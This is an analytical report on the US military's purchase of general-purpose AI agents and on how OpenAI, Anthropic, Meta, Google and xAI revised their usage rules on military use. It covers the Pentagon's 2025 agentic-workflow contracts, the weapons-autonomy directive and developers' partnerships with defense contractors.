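# Military purchases of general-purpose AI agents and AI developers' reversals on military use

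## General-purpose agents, weapon autonomy and how the Pentagon buys AI

General-purpose AI models are programs that write, summarize, translate, produce code and interpret images on instruction. A few companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable models and are often called frontier developers. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the leading developers dropped or loosened their rules against military use. In June and July 2025, four of them, starting with OpenAI, signed contracts to develop AI agents for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which also calls itself the Department of War). By late 2026, general-purpose models were running on both the Pentagon's unclassified and classified networks.

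Militaries have bought AI for years, much of it for particular weapons and sensors. Buying an agent that can do almost any office, intelligence or network task is different, and it matters for proposals to ban or limit agents above some level of capability or independence. If militaries want such agents, these proposals will lose the support of some of the states they most need. A state that exempts its own armed forces keeps the technology in production and gives its rivals a reason to exempt theirs. It is an empirical question whether militaries want general agents or only better weapons and faster paperwork.

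### A weapon, a model and an agent

*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, uses a drone as its example of an autonomous weapon. The drone identifies military installations and fires on them with no operator confirming the shot. Its autonomy is narrow. Engineers build and test the software for one kind of task on one kind of weapon, and the drone cannot draft a memo or search an archive.

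A general model that answers questions is a different product. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal platform that gave its staff Google's model Gemini. An officer might paste forty pages of travel regulations into such a system and ask whether a claim is allowable. The model produces an answer, and the officer takes any further action.

A general-purpose agent carries out a task through a series of steps that nobody wrote beforehand. Suppose a supply officer instructs one to find out why six helicopters are out of service and to fix what it can. The model generates a database query, and the software around it runs the query and feeds back the result. The model then generates the next step, perhaps a search of warehouse stock. This loop repeats until the agent has drafted the orders for parts or, if its permissions allow, placed them. The officer may approve each step,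 only the last, or none. An agentic workflow is a work process in which agents carry out some of the steps this way, with or without a human check at each.

These categories can overlap in practice. In January 2026, two Pentagon organizations opened a $100 million contest for technology that directs swarms of drones on a commander's orders. Toh and Ayoub describe one successful entry, led by the software company Applied Intuition. The team plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into machine-readable instructions. That would put a general-purpose model inside a weapon system, but in a narrow role closer to translating orders than to piloting drones. It is therefore hard to judge how a model will be used from its name in a contract without also knowing what the military connects it to and how many steps in a row it leaves to the software.

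### One model, many jobs

Developers train a general model on an enormous range of text, code and images, and it acquires many abilities together. Users then choose the task by writing an instruction. The same model can draft a form from a template, or search intelligence files if it has a search tool and the right account. If it has a command line on a computer network, it can administer that network or look for a way to break into one. Only the instruction, the tools and the accounts it may use need to change between these tasks.

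*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) calls AI the "quintessential 'dual-use' technology" because the same advances help in the marketplace and on the battlefield. General-purpose models are dual-use in a stronger sense than the term usually covers, because the same model can also do different military jobs. The Pentagon has organized itself accordingly. Its Artificial Intelligence Rapid Capabilities Cell, created in 2024 to speed up the adoption of these models, covers weapons development, command and control, intelligence and administration. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) likewise calls for AI that agencies customize or build for themselves to support "multiple missions where possible".

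An agent that is available for a new job may still not be used for it. Someone has to connect the model to the new data, get approval to run it on the network in question and answer for the result. The developer's usage policy (its published rules on what customers may do) may forbid the new job, or the model may refuse it because of how the developer trained it. Most of these obstacles are matters of permission, which is easier to change than a weapon design. A contract for office work is therefore poor evidence of whether a military wants an agent for targeting or will ever have one.

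Much of the work states might give to AI agents looks like a series of separate tasks, so they may not need agents to do it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that a broad collection of AI services could supply the general intelligence people expect from a single all-purpose agent, with agents as only one class of product among the services. Sotala (2020) summarizes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. If Drexler is right, states would lose little by giving up general agents, but doing so would make them safer only if they kept others, and their own armed forces, from building such agents.

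That last step is not part of Drexler's proposal but an inference from two of its claims, that general agents offer no compelling value over services and that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build. A service can also have broad knowledge. Sotala's example is superintelligent translation, which would take detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science but would still count as a service because the task has an end. The OpenAI model in the drone contest might pass as a service on this definition, but the agent with the helicopters, told to fix what it can, fits it badly. Four years later, Drexler judged that the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. Military purchasing is some evidence against his claim about value, since a buyer with a great deal of money, free to order bounded services,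 has asked for agents.

### How the Pentagon buys AI

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed the 2025 contracts as other transaction agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government purchases. Congress first authorized these agreements as a pilot in 1989 so that universities and other unusual suppliers could build prototypes for the military, and later extended the authority to the whole department. Citing the Government Accountability Office, Toh and Ayoub put spending under these agreements at $1.8 billion in 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024. Most of the money has gone to large traditional defense contractors, which often qualify under a loose definition of "nontraditional".

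These agreements appeal to software companies because they let a company skip much of the paperwork, including certified cost data, negotiate terms, and have more room to keep the intellectual property in what it builds. Bowne surveyed and interviewed people who make business decisions at AI firms and found that they regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its ordinary contracting rules. They wanted flexible, negotiated terms and a quick award. Flexible terms leave the two sides to bargain over what the military may do with a model, which is one reason the wording of these agreements matters.

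An agreement of this type usually begins with a prototype. If the Pentagon chose the supplier through competition and the prototype succeeds, the law allows a follow-on production contract without a second competition, so a fairly small first award can lead to a large program. Prototypes can also be in real use. The Pentagon's definition of fielding a weapon includes prototyping efforts that put it into operational use, and a prototype of an office agent can have real users from its first week.

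Headline sums need the same care, because a contract's ceiling, the most the government may spend, can be far higher than the obligated amount, which is what it has legally committed so far. The Army's 2021 agreement with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets had a ceiling of about $22 billion. By 2023 the program had cost around $1.5 billion, and it never produced a headset the Army wanted to keep. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson reported in spring 2026 that the Pentagon had obligated about $2 million under OpenAI's agreement with the CDAO, or one percent of its $200 million ceiling. OpenAI's little-noticed contract to train staff at US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, was worth more than that obligated amount, at $3.5 million.

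The obligated amount is a minimum for only one purchasing channel, so the one percent does not show that the military barely uses these models. Some of the money goes through other companies. Anthropic, for instance, has supplied its model Claude to the military through the systems of Palantir, a data-analytics company, and Amazon, and payments to a middleman may not appear under the developer's name.

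The network a model runs on helps show what the military could use it for, which the price does not. The Pentagon keeps its data on separate networks, with few and closely guarded links between them. The unclassified network carries ordinary business, including sensitive material such as personnel records. A secret network carries much of the planning and command of operations, and a top-secret one carries the most closely held intelligence. The developer or a cloud company has to install a model separately at each level, on computers that the government has approved for that level. According to Toh and Ayoub, the department had certified Claude and xAI's model Grok for classified systems by March 2026. Such approval makes it possible to use a model in operational work, but does not show whether anyone there is using it as an agent or just asking it questions.

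Outsiders can check little of this. Other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the main public record of federal spending, because they fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules. Poulson relied on a second database, whose main website began redirecting visitors in February 2026 to a system that requires a login. A security researcher had inserted two fake one-dollar subawards to OpenAI to show that this database accepted false entries, and they were still there when Poulson wrote. Pentagon bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending, and the military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret. Even the Pentagon may lack data on how a product works if the supplier treats that information as proprietary.

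### What the weapons directive covers

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out the Department of Defense's public rules for autonomous weapons and replaced a version from 2012. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept this phrase, which the think tank CNAS (2023) noted had been a key part of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

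According to the Congressional Research Service, which Toh and Ayoub cite, the phrase requires broad human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon operates, but a person need not approve each shot. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, though Lawfare, a national-security law publication, found the misperception that it does both inside and outside the Pentagon. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

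Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include certain operator-supervised defenses against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The review's practical effect is hard to judge. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever had to go through it, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true.

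The directive does not cover general-purpose agents as such. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and every autonomous system that is not a weapon system, so it does not apply to an agent that breaks into a foreign network or one that orders helicopter parts. An agent that reads intelligence reports and proposes a list of targets is a harder case. If an operator selects the targets, the weapon that strikes them counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from the senior review, even if the operator did little more than accept the list. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive also does not bind the CIA.

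Extending the directive to cover general-purpose agents would be awkward. Reviewers approve a weapon for particular missions, targets and surroundings, and a substantial change in any of them can require a new review. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. That is a sensible way to test a drone, but a general-purpose agent's use can change with each user's instructions.

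The 2023 text of the directive may not last, because NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update, including one that shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) attributed part of the dispute to the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons".

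A separate order, National Security Memorandum 25 of 2024, covered military AI outside weapons. It required impact assessments and testing for "high-impact" uses, but agencies could waive these requirements for up to a year at a time and renew the waivers without limit. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum, and the White House ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems to replace it. The new policy, also due within 90 days, should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate".

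## Developers' changed rules on military use and their deals with defense contractors

The Pentagon's weapons directive does not cover most general-purpose agents, so in 2023 the clearest written limits on what a soldier could do with a language model came from the company that had trained it. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, reviewed the usage policies of 30 developers and explained that companies make them binding by writing them into the terms of service or the model's license. A customer who breaks the rules may lose access or be allowed fewer queries. But the company can change the rules whenever it likes.

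Four developers changed their rules or principles on military use. OpenAI deleted a ban on it, and Anthropic gave itself the right to write exceptions into government contracts. Meta waived its ban only for US agencies and their suppliers, and Google withdrew a promise about its own conduct. OpenAI's deletion covered any army the company was willing to serve, while Meta's waiver, as first announced, covered only the United States.

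### The texts before and after

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version forbade users to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and kept weapons as an example ("develop or use weapons"), but dropped "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept revealed within days in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes that day's change only as an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

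The old wording banned military use as a whole, so an army clerk who used ChatGPT to summarize a supply contract was arguably in breach. The new wording instead banned harmful acts by anyone, which allowed the clerk's use but left it unclear whether many other uses were allowed, such as planning a troop movement or sorting intelligence. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, declined to tell The Intercept whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Felix did confirm that the military, like anyone else, could not use the service to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property.

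OpenAI tightened its rules again after signing its Pentagon contract. Its *Usage policies* (2025), in force from October 29 of that year, barred "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons" and barred national security or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". In less than two years, OpenAI's policies had gone from forbidding military work to not mentioning it, and then to letting customers request approval for it.

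Anthropic never had a general ban on military use. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbade customers to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons". It also listed "battlefield management applications" among prohibited business uses, in the same item as facial recognition and predictive policing. An army could have used Claude for payroll without breaking either rule. The only exceptions for public bodies allowed US law enforcement a few uses, such as call centers and the search for missing persons.

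Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force from June 6, 2024, kept the battlefield item and added a clause about governments. The clause lets Anthropic tailor the restrictions to a customer's mission and legal powers in contracts with "certain governmental customers", provided that it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The policy also dropped "utilize" from its weapons rule, which now covered producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing weapons, so the public text no longer expressly barred using them.

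Anthropic announced the first exceptions that June in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. They allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity so that diplomats could try to prevent it. The uses it still forbade included "the design or use of weapons", disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at the second level of Anthropic's scale for how dangerous a model's abilities could be.

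An exception for intelligence analysis is a broad one for a general-purpose model, because many other government activities depend on that analysis. An analysis that finds an armored brigade massing near a border can lead to a phone call between foreign ministers or to an air strike, and the model may do the same work in either case.

Meta's written rules were, and still are, the strictest of the four. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, for a model released in 2023, prohibited uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta repeated the ban for Llama 3. In November 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), by Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was making Llama available to US agencies, including those working on defense, and to private companies supporting them. Clegg named 14 partners, including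 Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI.

Yet Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, contains the same ban on military and warfare use and mentions no exception. Someone who read only that policy would think Lockheed Martin's use of Llama breached it. Meta chooses which customers receive a waiver, and the ban still applies to any user without one, including a foreign army. It is doubtful that the ban has any effect on such users, because Meta publishes Llama's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on a private computer without Meta's knowledge.

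xAI appears never to have had a ban on military use. The company dates only from 2023. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 forbade users to develop biological, chemical or other weapons of mass destruction, but did not mention armed forces or conventional weapons. It had nothing to reverse before it signed with the Pentagon in July 2025.

### Google from Project Maven to 2025

Google's change goes back further, to a staff revolt in 2018. Google had developed some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage with AI. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition that April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the following month. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military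 and governments* gives the number of signatures as more than 4,000. Google decided not to renew the contract, and a few days after it confirmed this, Pichai published a set of AI principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Maven continued without Google and grew into the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting.

Google's list of "AI applications we will not pursue" included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In the same post, Pichai promised that Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

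Google's 2018 pledge suited the product that had prompted it, software that picks objects out of drone video, because such software has a fairly clear principal purpose. A general model that writes emails for millions of people and could also draft a strike plan has no clear principal purpose, so Google could probably have sold one to the Pentagon for most jobs without breaking the pledge. The pledge would still have ruled out a system that Google built specially for targeting.

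Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, confirmed from screenshots that the passage had been removed from the page. The replacement, set out in Google's *Responsible AI*, has three broad tenets and no list of excluded applications. Google now promises to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether the benefits of a piece of work substantially outweigh its risks. In its *AI Principles*, Google also commits to "appropriate human oversight".

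One factor in Google's new assessment is whether a job needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on widely available, general-purpose technology. The 2018 principles similarly distinguished general-purpose tools from custom solutions. Google does not explain which kind of work it would approve more readily. Presumably it would favor general-purpose technology, since a company that sells the same model to everybody can regard itself as less involved in what any one customer does with it. If so, the assessment is more lenient toward the systems that can do the widest range of military jobs.

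Staff opposition continued after 2018 but was no longer effective. Time magazine reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had signed a letter that May asking the company to end its military contracts. Google withdrew the pledge in February 2025. That April, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union, partly because of the withdrawal, but Google did not restore the pledge.

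### What the public rules forbid in late 2026

New versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies took effect in November 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, part of a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates Anthropic's to November 12. The 2025 text applies to downloadable Llama models. Google's rules for users are in its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which it last modified seven weeks before it withdrew the pledge.

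| Developer | Public rule on weapons and warfare | Public rule on surveillance | How a military customer can get an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No weapons development, procurement or use | No real-time biometric identification in public spaces; no monitoring of individuals' private information without their authorization | Review by the company, case by case |
| Anthropic | No design, production or testing of weapons; no software for targeting, fire control or engagement | No tracking of people without consent, including for "battlefield management" | A government contract with its own restrictions |
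| Meta (Llama 4) | No military or warfare use at all | No espionage | A waiver for US agencies and their contractors |
| Google | No rule on weapons as such; no violence or incitement to violence | No tracking or monitoring of people without consent | Exceptions where benefits to the public outweigh the harm |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has become much more detailed about weapons since 2024. It now lists the operation of weapons again, along with retrofitted hardware and the arming of drones. The clause on government contracts is unchanged. Anthropic has also added a sentence saying that the policy does not exclude any industry or line of business as such, which makes explicit that an arms manufacturer can be a customer for its non-weapons work.

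OpenAI has given the fullest explanation of what its approval depends on. In July 2026 it published principles for national security partnerships. They rule out support for mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or public oversight, and high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, including decisions over the use of force. They do not exclude offensive military operations, and they allow work on targeting, with closer scrutiny of systems that automate large parts of it.

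OpenAI's idea of human judgment closely resembles the Pentagon's. A person need not approve each action a system takes, but people must make informed decisions about the kind of target, where and for how long the system may operate, and its other constraints. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) restates a more absolute limit from its Pentagon agreement, that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. In 2026, a dispute arose over how far such contractual limits bind the military.

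Rules about weapons don't cover most of the military work an agent could do. Another rule in OpenAI's policy matters more for agents. It forbids customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and the policy lists national security as a sensitive area. This rule would allow an agent to draft an order for helicopter parts, but not to cancel a soldier's security clearance without human review. Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems. It also requires that a qualified person be able to stop any equipment that moves through shared space on the model's instructions, which would cover an unarmed drone.

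Google's and Meta's positions are harder to determine from their public rules. According to Klyman's review, Google's user policy had no explicit ban on weapons-related content in April 2024, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did. Google has withdrawn its 2018 pledge, which restricted its own conduct, and its rules for users do not replace it. Its cloud terms of July 2025 prohibited illegal activity, including violence that can cause death or serious injury (Google, 2025). That wording probably does not cover lawful violence by a state. Meta's newer models run on its own servers under terms that ConductAtlas recorded in August 2026 and a separate acceptable use policy, so the military ban in the Llama license does not determine what customers may do with them.

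### The companies' reasons and their critics

OpenAI first said it made the deletion for clarity. Felix said the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply, now that ordinary users could build their own chatbots with OpenAI's tools. In a second email to The Intercept, OpenAI gave a different reason, which was that it wanted to take on some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a fuller statement quoted in EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording*, OpenAI said the tools would help secure open-source software on which critical infrastructure depends, and that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" use would have allowed this.

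That complaint about the old wording is fair, but it justifies only an exception for defensive cybersecurity, whereas OpenAI removed the whole ban. Clarity is an even weaker reason, because "military and warfare" was already about as clear as such a phrase can be, and after the change the company's spokesperson would not specify how much military work the new rule covered.

Critics made a similar point at the time. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, found the remaining language vague and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it. She also found the timing notable because AI systems were being used in targeting in Gaza. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risk of military use, thought the policy had shifted its focus from safety to legality, which mattered because much weapons development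 and warfare is lawful. She expected biased and inaccurate models to increase civilian casualties. Her concern about accuracy is now dated, since today's models are far stronger than those of early 2024, but her point about legality still applies.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, predicted that replacing a rule about warfare with one about weapons would let OpenAI support "operational infrastructures" as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense. Suchman called the distinction disingenuous, because command-and-control systems are part of how a weapon works. The deals of the following year confirmed the prediction. People can disagree with the moral judgment, but the distinction is hard to apply in practice because, with a general model, the infrastructure and the weapon may use the same software.

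The other developers justified their changes less by clarity than by the good that governments could do with AI. Anthropic wrote that AI could change how "elected governments serve their constituents and promote peace and security". It described the exceptions as carefully calibrated and promised to evaluate its partnerships regularly. This approach is reasonable for a customer with many harmless uses and some dangerous ones. But the company that weighs the benefits against the risks also stands to gain from the contract, and the public does not see the contract or the evaluation.

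Clegg argued that China and other countries were racing to build their own open models. He expected one open standard to emerge worldwide, as had happened with Linux and Android, and thought it would be better if that standard were American. He also pointed to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of principles that the United States and many allies have committed to. Meyer (2024), a columnist at Fortune, linked Meta's military offer to its battle over open-source AI and doubted that the company could easily convince the United States that a truly open standard served national security.

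Clegg's argument supports releasing models openly better than it supports waiving the military ban, since Llama could have become a world standard with the ban in place. The waiver makes more sense as a way to win political support in Washington for open models, which some officials thought helped China. The stated reasons could still be true, and Clegg was open about wanting government support for American open-source AI.

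Google's post also started from a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". In it, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. Fortune (2025) noted that the new principles appeared just weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, and that the post did not mention the promises it replaced. Senator Markey's *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* criticized the same omission. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the post came closest to mentioning them in its commitment to "pursue AI responsibly", which he called "vague language".

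The argument about democracies explains why Google would want to work for the Pentagon, which the 2018 principles already allowed, but not why a company guided by human rights would need to drop a promise not to build surveillance tools that violate international norms. Google could answer that the new text still commits it to international law, as it does. It could also answer that a list from 2018 no longer fitted a general-purpose technology, but it did not spell out that argument for weapons.

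Many critics suspected that the companies changed their rules for money. The Intercept called work for the Defense Department "extremely lucrative", and several of these companies were spending heavily on training models. But the sums in public records so far are modest. By the spring after OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the Pentagon had obligated $2 million under it, too little to persuade a large company to rewrite its rules. Developers may have expected much more later, or wanted the standing with government that defense work brings. They may also have feared being the last to enter the military market. Meta's announcement and Anthropic's deal with Palantir came in the same week of November 2024, which fits that explanation. None of this proves a motive, and the companies may well have believed the reasons they gave.

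By 2026 OpenAI had a stronger defense of its changed rules than clarity. It argued in its July principles that decisions about how governments use AI belong to accountable democratic institutions and should not fall to "a small group of private actors". The argument has some merit, because a few executives who decide which lawful military operations may have the best software have power that nobody elected them to use. But a supplier who declines a job does not govern anyone, and manufacturers routinely refuse to sell for particular purposes. OpenAI also does not fully follow its own argument, since it keeps a list of uses it will not support.

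### General models inside contractors' products

AI developers usually get their models onto classified networks through companies that already operate there. A contractor such as Palantir has the security approvals and has connected its software to the customer's databases. When an analyst types a question, this software looks up records the analyst is allowed to see and sends them to the model with the question. The model runs on approved computers, often those of a cloud company. Permissions in the contractor's software determine whether any further step the model proposes is carried out. The model remains general-purpose, and the contractor and the military customer set many of the practical limits on its use.

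On November 7, 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced an arrangement that made Claude available to US intelligence and defense agencies. Claude ran inside Palantir's AI platform on Amazon's cloud, in an environment approved for data up to the secret level. The companies described a general job, which was to process large amounts of complex data, find patterns, review documents and help officials decide under time pressure. As a sales example, Palantir cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built on Palantir's platform and Claude, to automate much of its underwriting, the work of pricing risks. This cut one process from two weeks to three hours. Palantir offered the US government and its allies the same advantage, so a contractor was selling agentic workflows to the military eight months before the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts.

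OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, was much narrower. The companies announced in December 2024 that they would use OpenAI's general-purpose models for one task, defending against drones. An operator doing this work has seconds to tell from radar tracks and camera images whether an approaching object is a bird, a friendly aircraft or an attacker. The models were to be trained on Anduril's data about drone threats, then combine this information quickly and reduce the operator's workload. Of the partnerships, this one was the closest to the firing of a weapon, although the targets were drones.

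OpenAI maintained that protecting personnel from drones was consistent with its ban on harming people, though some of its employees questioned the deal. Eleven months earlier, the company had cited software security to justify the new wording of its rules. Most people would call a counter-drone system defensive, but the ability to identify aircraft is also useful to an attacker, and OpenAI now rejects a categorical line between offense and defense.

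Meta's partners had the widest range of uses. Clegg described Oracle using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Lockheed Martin used it to generate code, analyze data and improve business processes. Scale AI was fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of material) for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Each task is narrow, but the same model served all of them. Because Llama's weights are open, a contractor with its own copy can alter the model and run it on an isolated network without anything further from Meta.

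Thunderforge, a planning project led by Scale AI, comes closest to a general-purpose agent. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale a prototype contract for it in March 2025. Microsoft was to provide language models and Anduril its command software, and the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific were to use the system first. Military planners usually start with a commander's aim, write several possible plans, test them in war games and compare the results, which can take a large staff weeks. Scale proposed to have AI agents do parts of this work under human oversight, including drafting and simulating plans. Planning involves fuel, ships, weather, politics and the enemy's likely response, so an agent limited to one subject would be of little use.

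Three of these four arrangements used general models for general work or for many different jobs, and only the Anduril deal had a single narrow purpose. This is early evidence that the military market extended beyond weapons. However, the evidence comes almost entirely from announcements, and companies have an incentive to make their partnerships sound broad. Announcing agents for planning also doesn't show that any planner relied on them.

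### Permission and use

Usage policies are even weaker evidence of actual military use than announcements are. OpenAI's ban on military use may have done little to stop individual personnel from using ChatGPT. Within days of the company changing its policy, The Intercept found custom ChatGPT bots which suggested that US military personnel were already using the service to speed up paperwork. The year before, OpenAI had refused to tell the outlet whether it would enforce the ban at all.

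The ban mattered more to government lawyers. Klyman points out that most companies and users are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even when nobody enforces it. A department can hardly sign, pay for and defend before Congress a contract that forbids its entire line of work. Deleting or waiving the ban was therefore close to a precondition for official purchases. The dates of these changes are good evidence of when developers were ready to sell, but not of what anyone bought.

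A developer's public policy may not show everything the developer permits. A weapons manufacturer that the policy appears to exclude may have negotiated its own contract with the developer, and Klyman observes that regulators and the public would then know only the published terms. It is also unclear how far agreements with cloud companies and other distributors alter a developer's rules. Of ten leading developers in a 2023 survey that Klyman cites, only three disclosed how they enforced their policies.

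A contract can immediately lift a rule for a military customer, but the model may still refuse the work. Its trained refusals, which often match the policy, remain until someone retrains it or supplies a different version. When OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon in 2026, it made a related complaint that other laboratories had reduced or removed their safety guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work.

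## What the 2025 Pentagon contracts for agentic workflows say

The contracts of summer 2025 are better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted to buy than developers' public rules, which are evidence of what the developers were ready to sell. OpenAI received the first contract on June 16. *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), one of the Department of Defense's daily lists of new awards, describes the work in a single sentence. OpenAI was to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for national security problems in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" is the Pentagon's word for office functions such as payroll, purchasing and health records.

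Anthropic, Google and a company called AIQ Phase LLC received the other three contracts on July 14. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) describes each of them in almost the same words used for OpenAI's contract. AIQ Phase is evidently xAI, since the CDAO announced the same day that its four suppliers were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's announcement, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), said the awards were meant to "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". Doug Matty, who led the office, expected commercial AI to help with warfighting tasks and with "intelligence, business, and enterprise information systems". Together, these areas cover nearly everything the department does.

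### Ceilings and commitments

All four contracts are fixed-amount other transaction agreements for prototypes. The two sides settle the payments in advance, and the Pentagon does not reimburse actual costs. Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, for a combined $800 million. The trade publication Breaking Defense cautioned in *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* that the Pentagon would reach this total only if it exercised every option on every contract. An option is work that the buyer may, but need not, order later.

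At signing, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 under each agreement, or $7,999,992 for all four, which was one percent of the combined ceiling. Even the ceilings were modest for companies of this size. OpenAI was reporting about $10 billion in annualized revenue that June, so its ceiling equaled two percent of a year's revenue, and the money obligated at signing equaled 0.02 percent.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a contract-tracking entry last modified on March 31, 2026, lists the Pentagon's total recorded commitment to OpenAI as $1,999,999. That is one dollar more than at signing, and the extra dollar is probably an administrative entry. A month before that update, OpenAI had signed an amendment that put its models on classified networks, so the work had grown much more than the recorded money. OpenAI may have accepted a low price to win later business, or the Pentagon may have paid through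 other contracts.

The length of the agreements is less clear than their price. The Pentagon estimated in its notices that the work would finish in July 2026. But Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement, and HigherGov lists end dates in July 2027 for the awards to Anthropic, *HQ08832590014*, and AIQ Phase, *HQ08832590015*. The Pentagon has moved OpenAI's end date from June 2026 to June 2027.

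When OpenAI's award was announced, Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted it with other large Pentagon technology contracts, which spread a large announced total over several years and guarantee only a small part of it. Nine months later, OpenAI's agreement looked much like those contracts.

HigherGov lists the agreements as competed, so a successful prototype could lead straight to a production contract. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, an OpenAI spokesperson described the project as "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement".

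### What the buyer and the sellers meant by "agentic"

The CDAO's announcement uses the word "agentic" without defining it. The word does not appear in the department's contract notices or in the contract passages that The Intercept later quoted. Readers have to infer its meaning from what officials told reporters and how the companies described the work.

A CDAO official told Breaking Defense in June that OpenAI's work would go beyond the department's existing language models to "prototype agentic workflows". The publication took this to mean something like a virtual personal assistant for mundane tasks. A month later it described agents as software that acts on its own plans, for instance by booking the hotels it has suggested for a vacation.

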